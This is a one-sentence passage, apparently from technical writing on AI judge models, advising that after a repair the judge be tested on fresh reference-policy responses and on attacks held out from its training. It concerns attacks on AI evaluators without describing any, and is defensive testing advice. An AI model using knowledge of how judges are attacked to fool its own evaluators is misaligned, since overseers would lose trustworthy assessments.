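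After any repair, the developer should test the judge on new responses from the reference policy and on attacks that were not used in its training.
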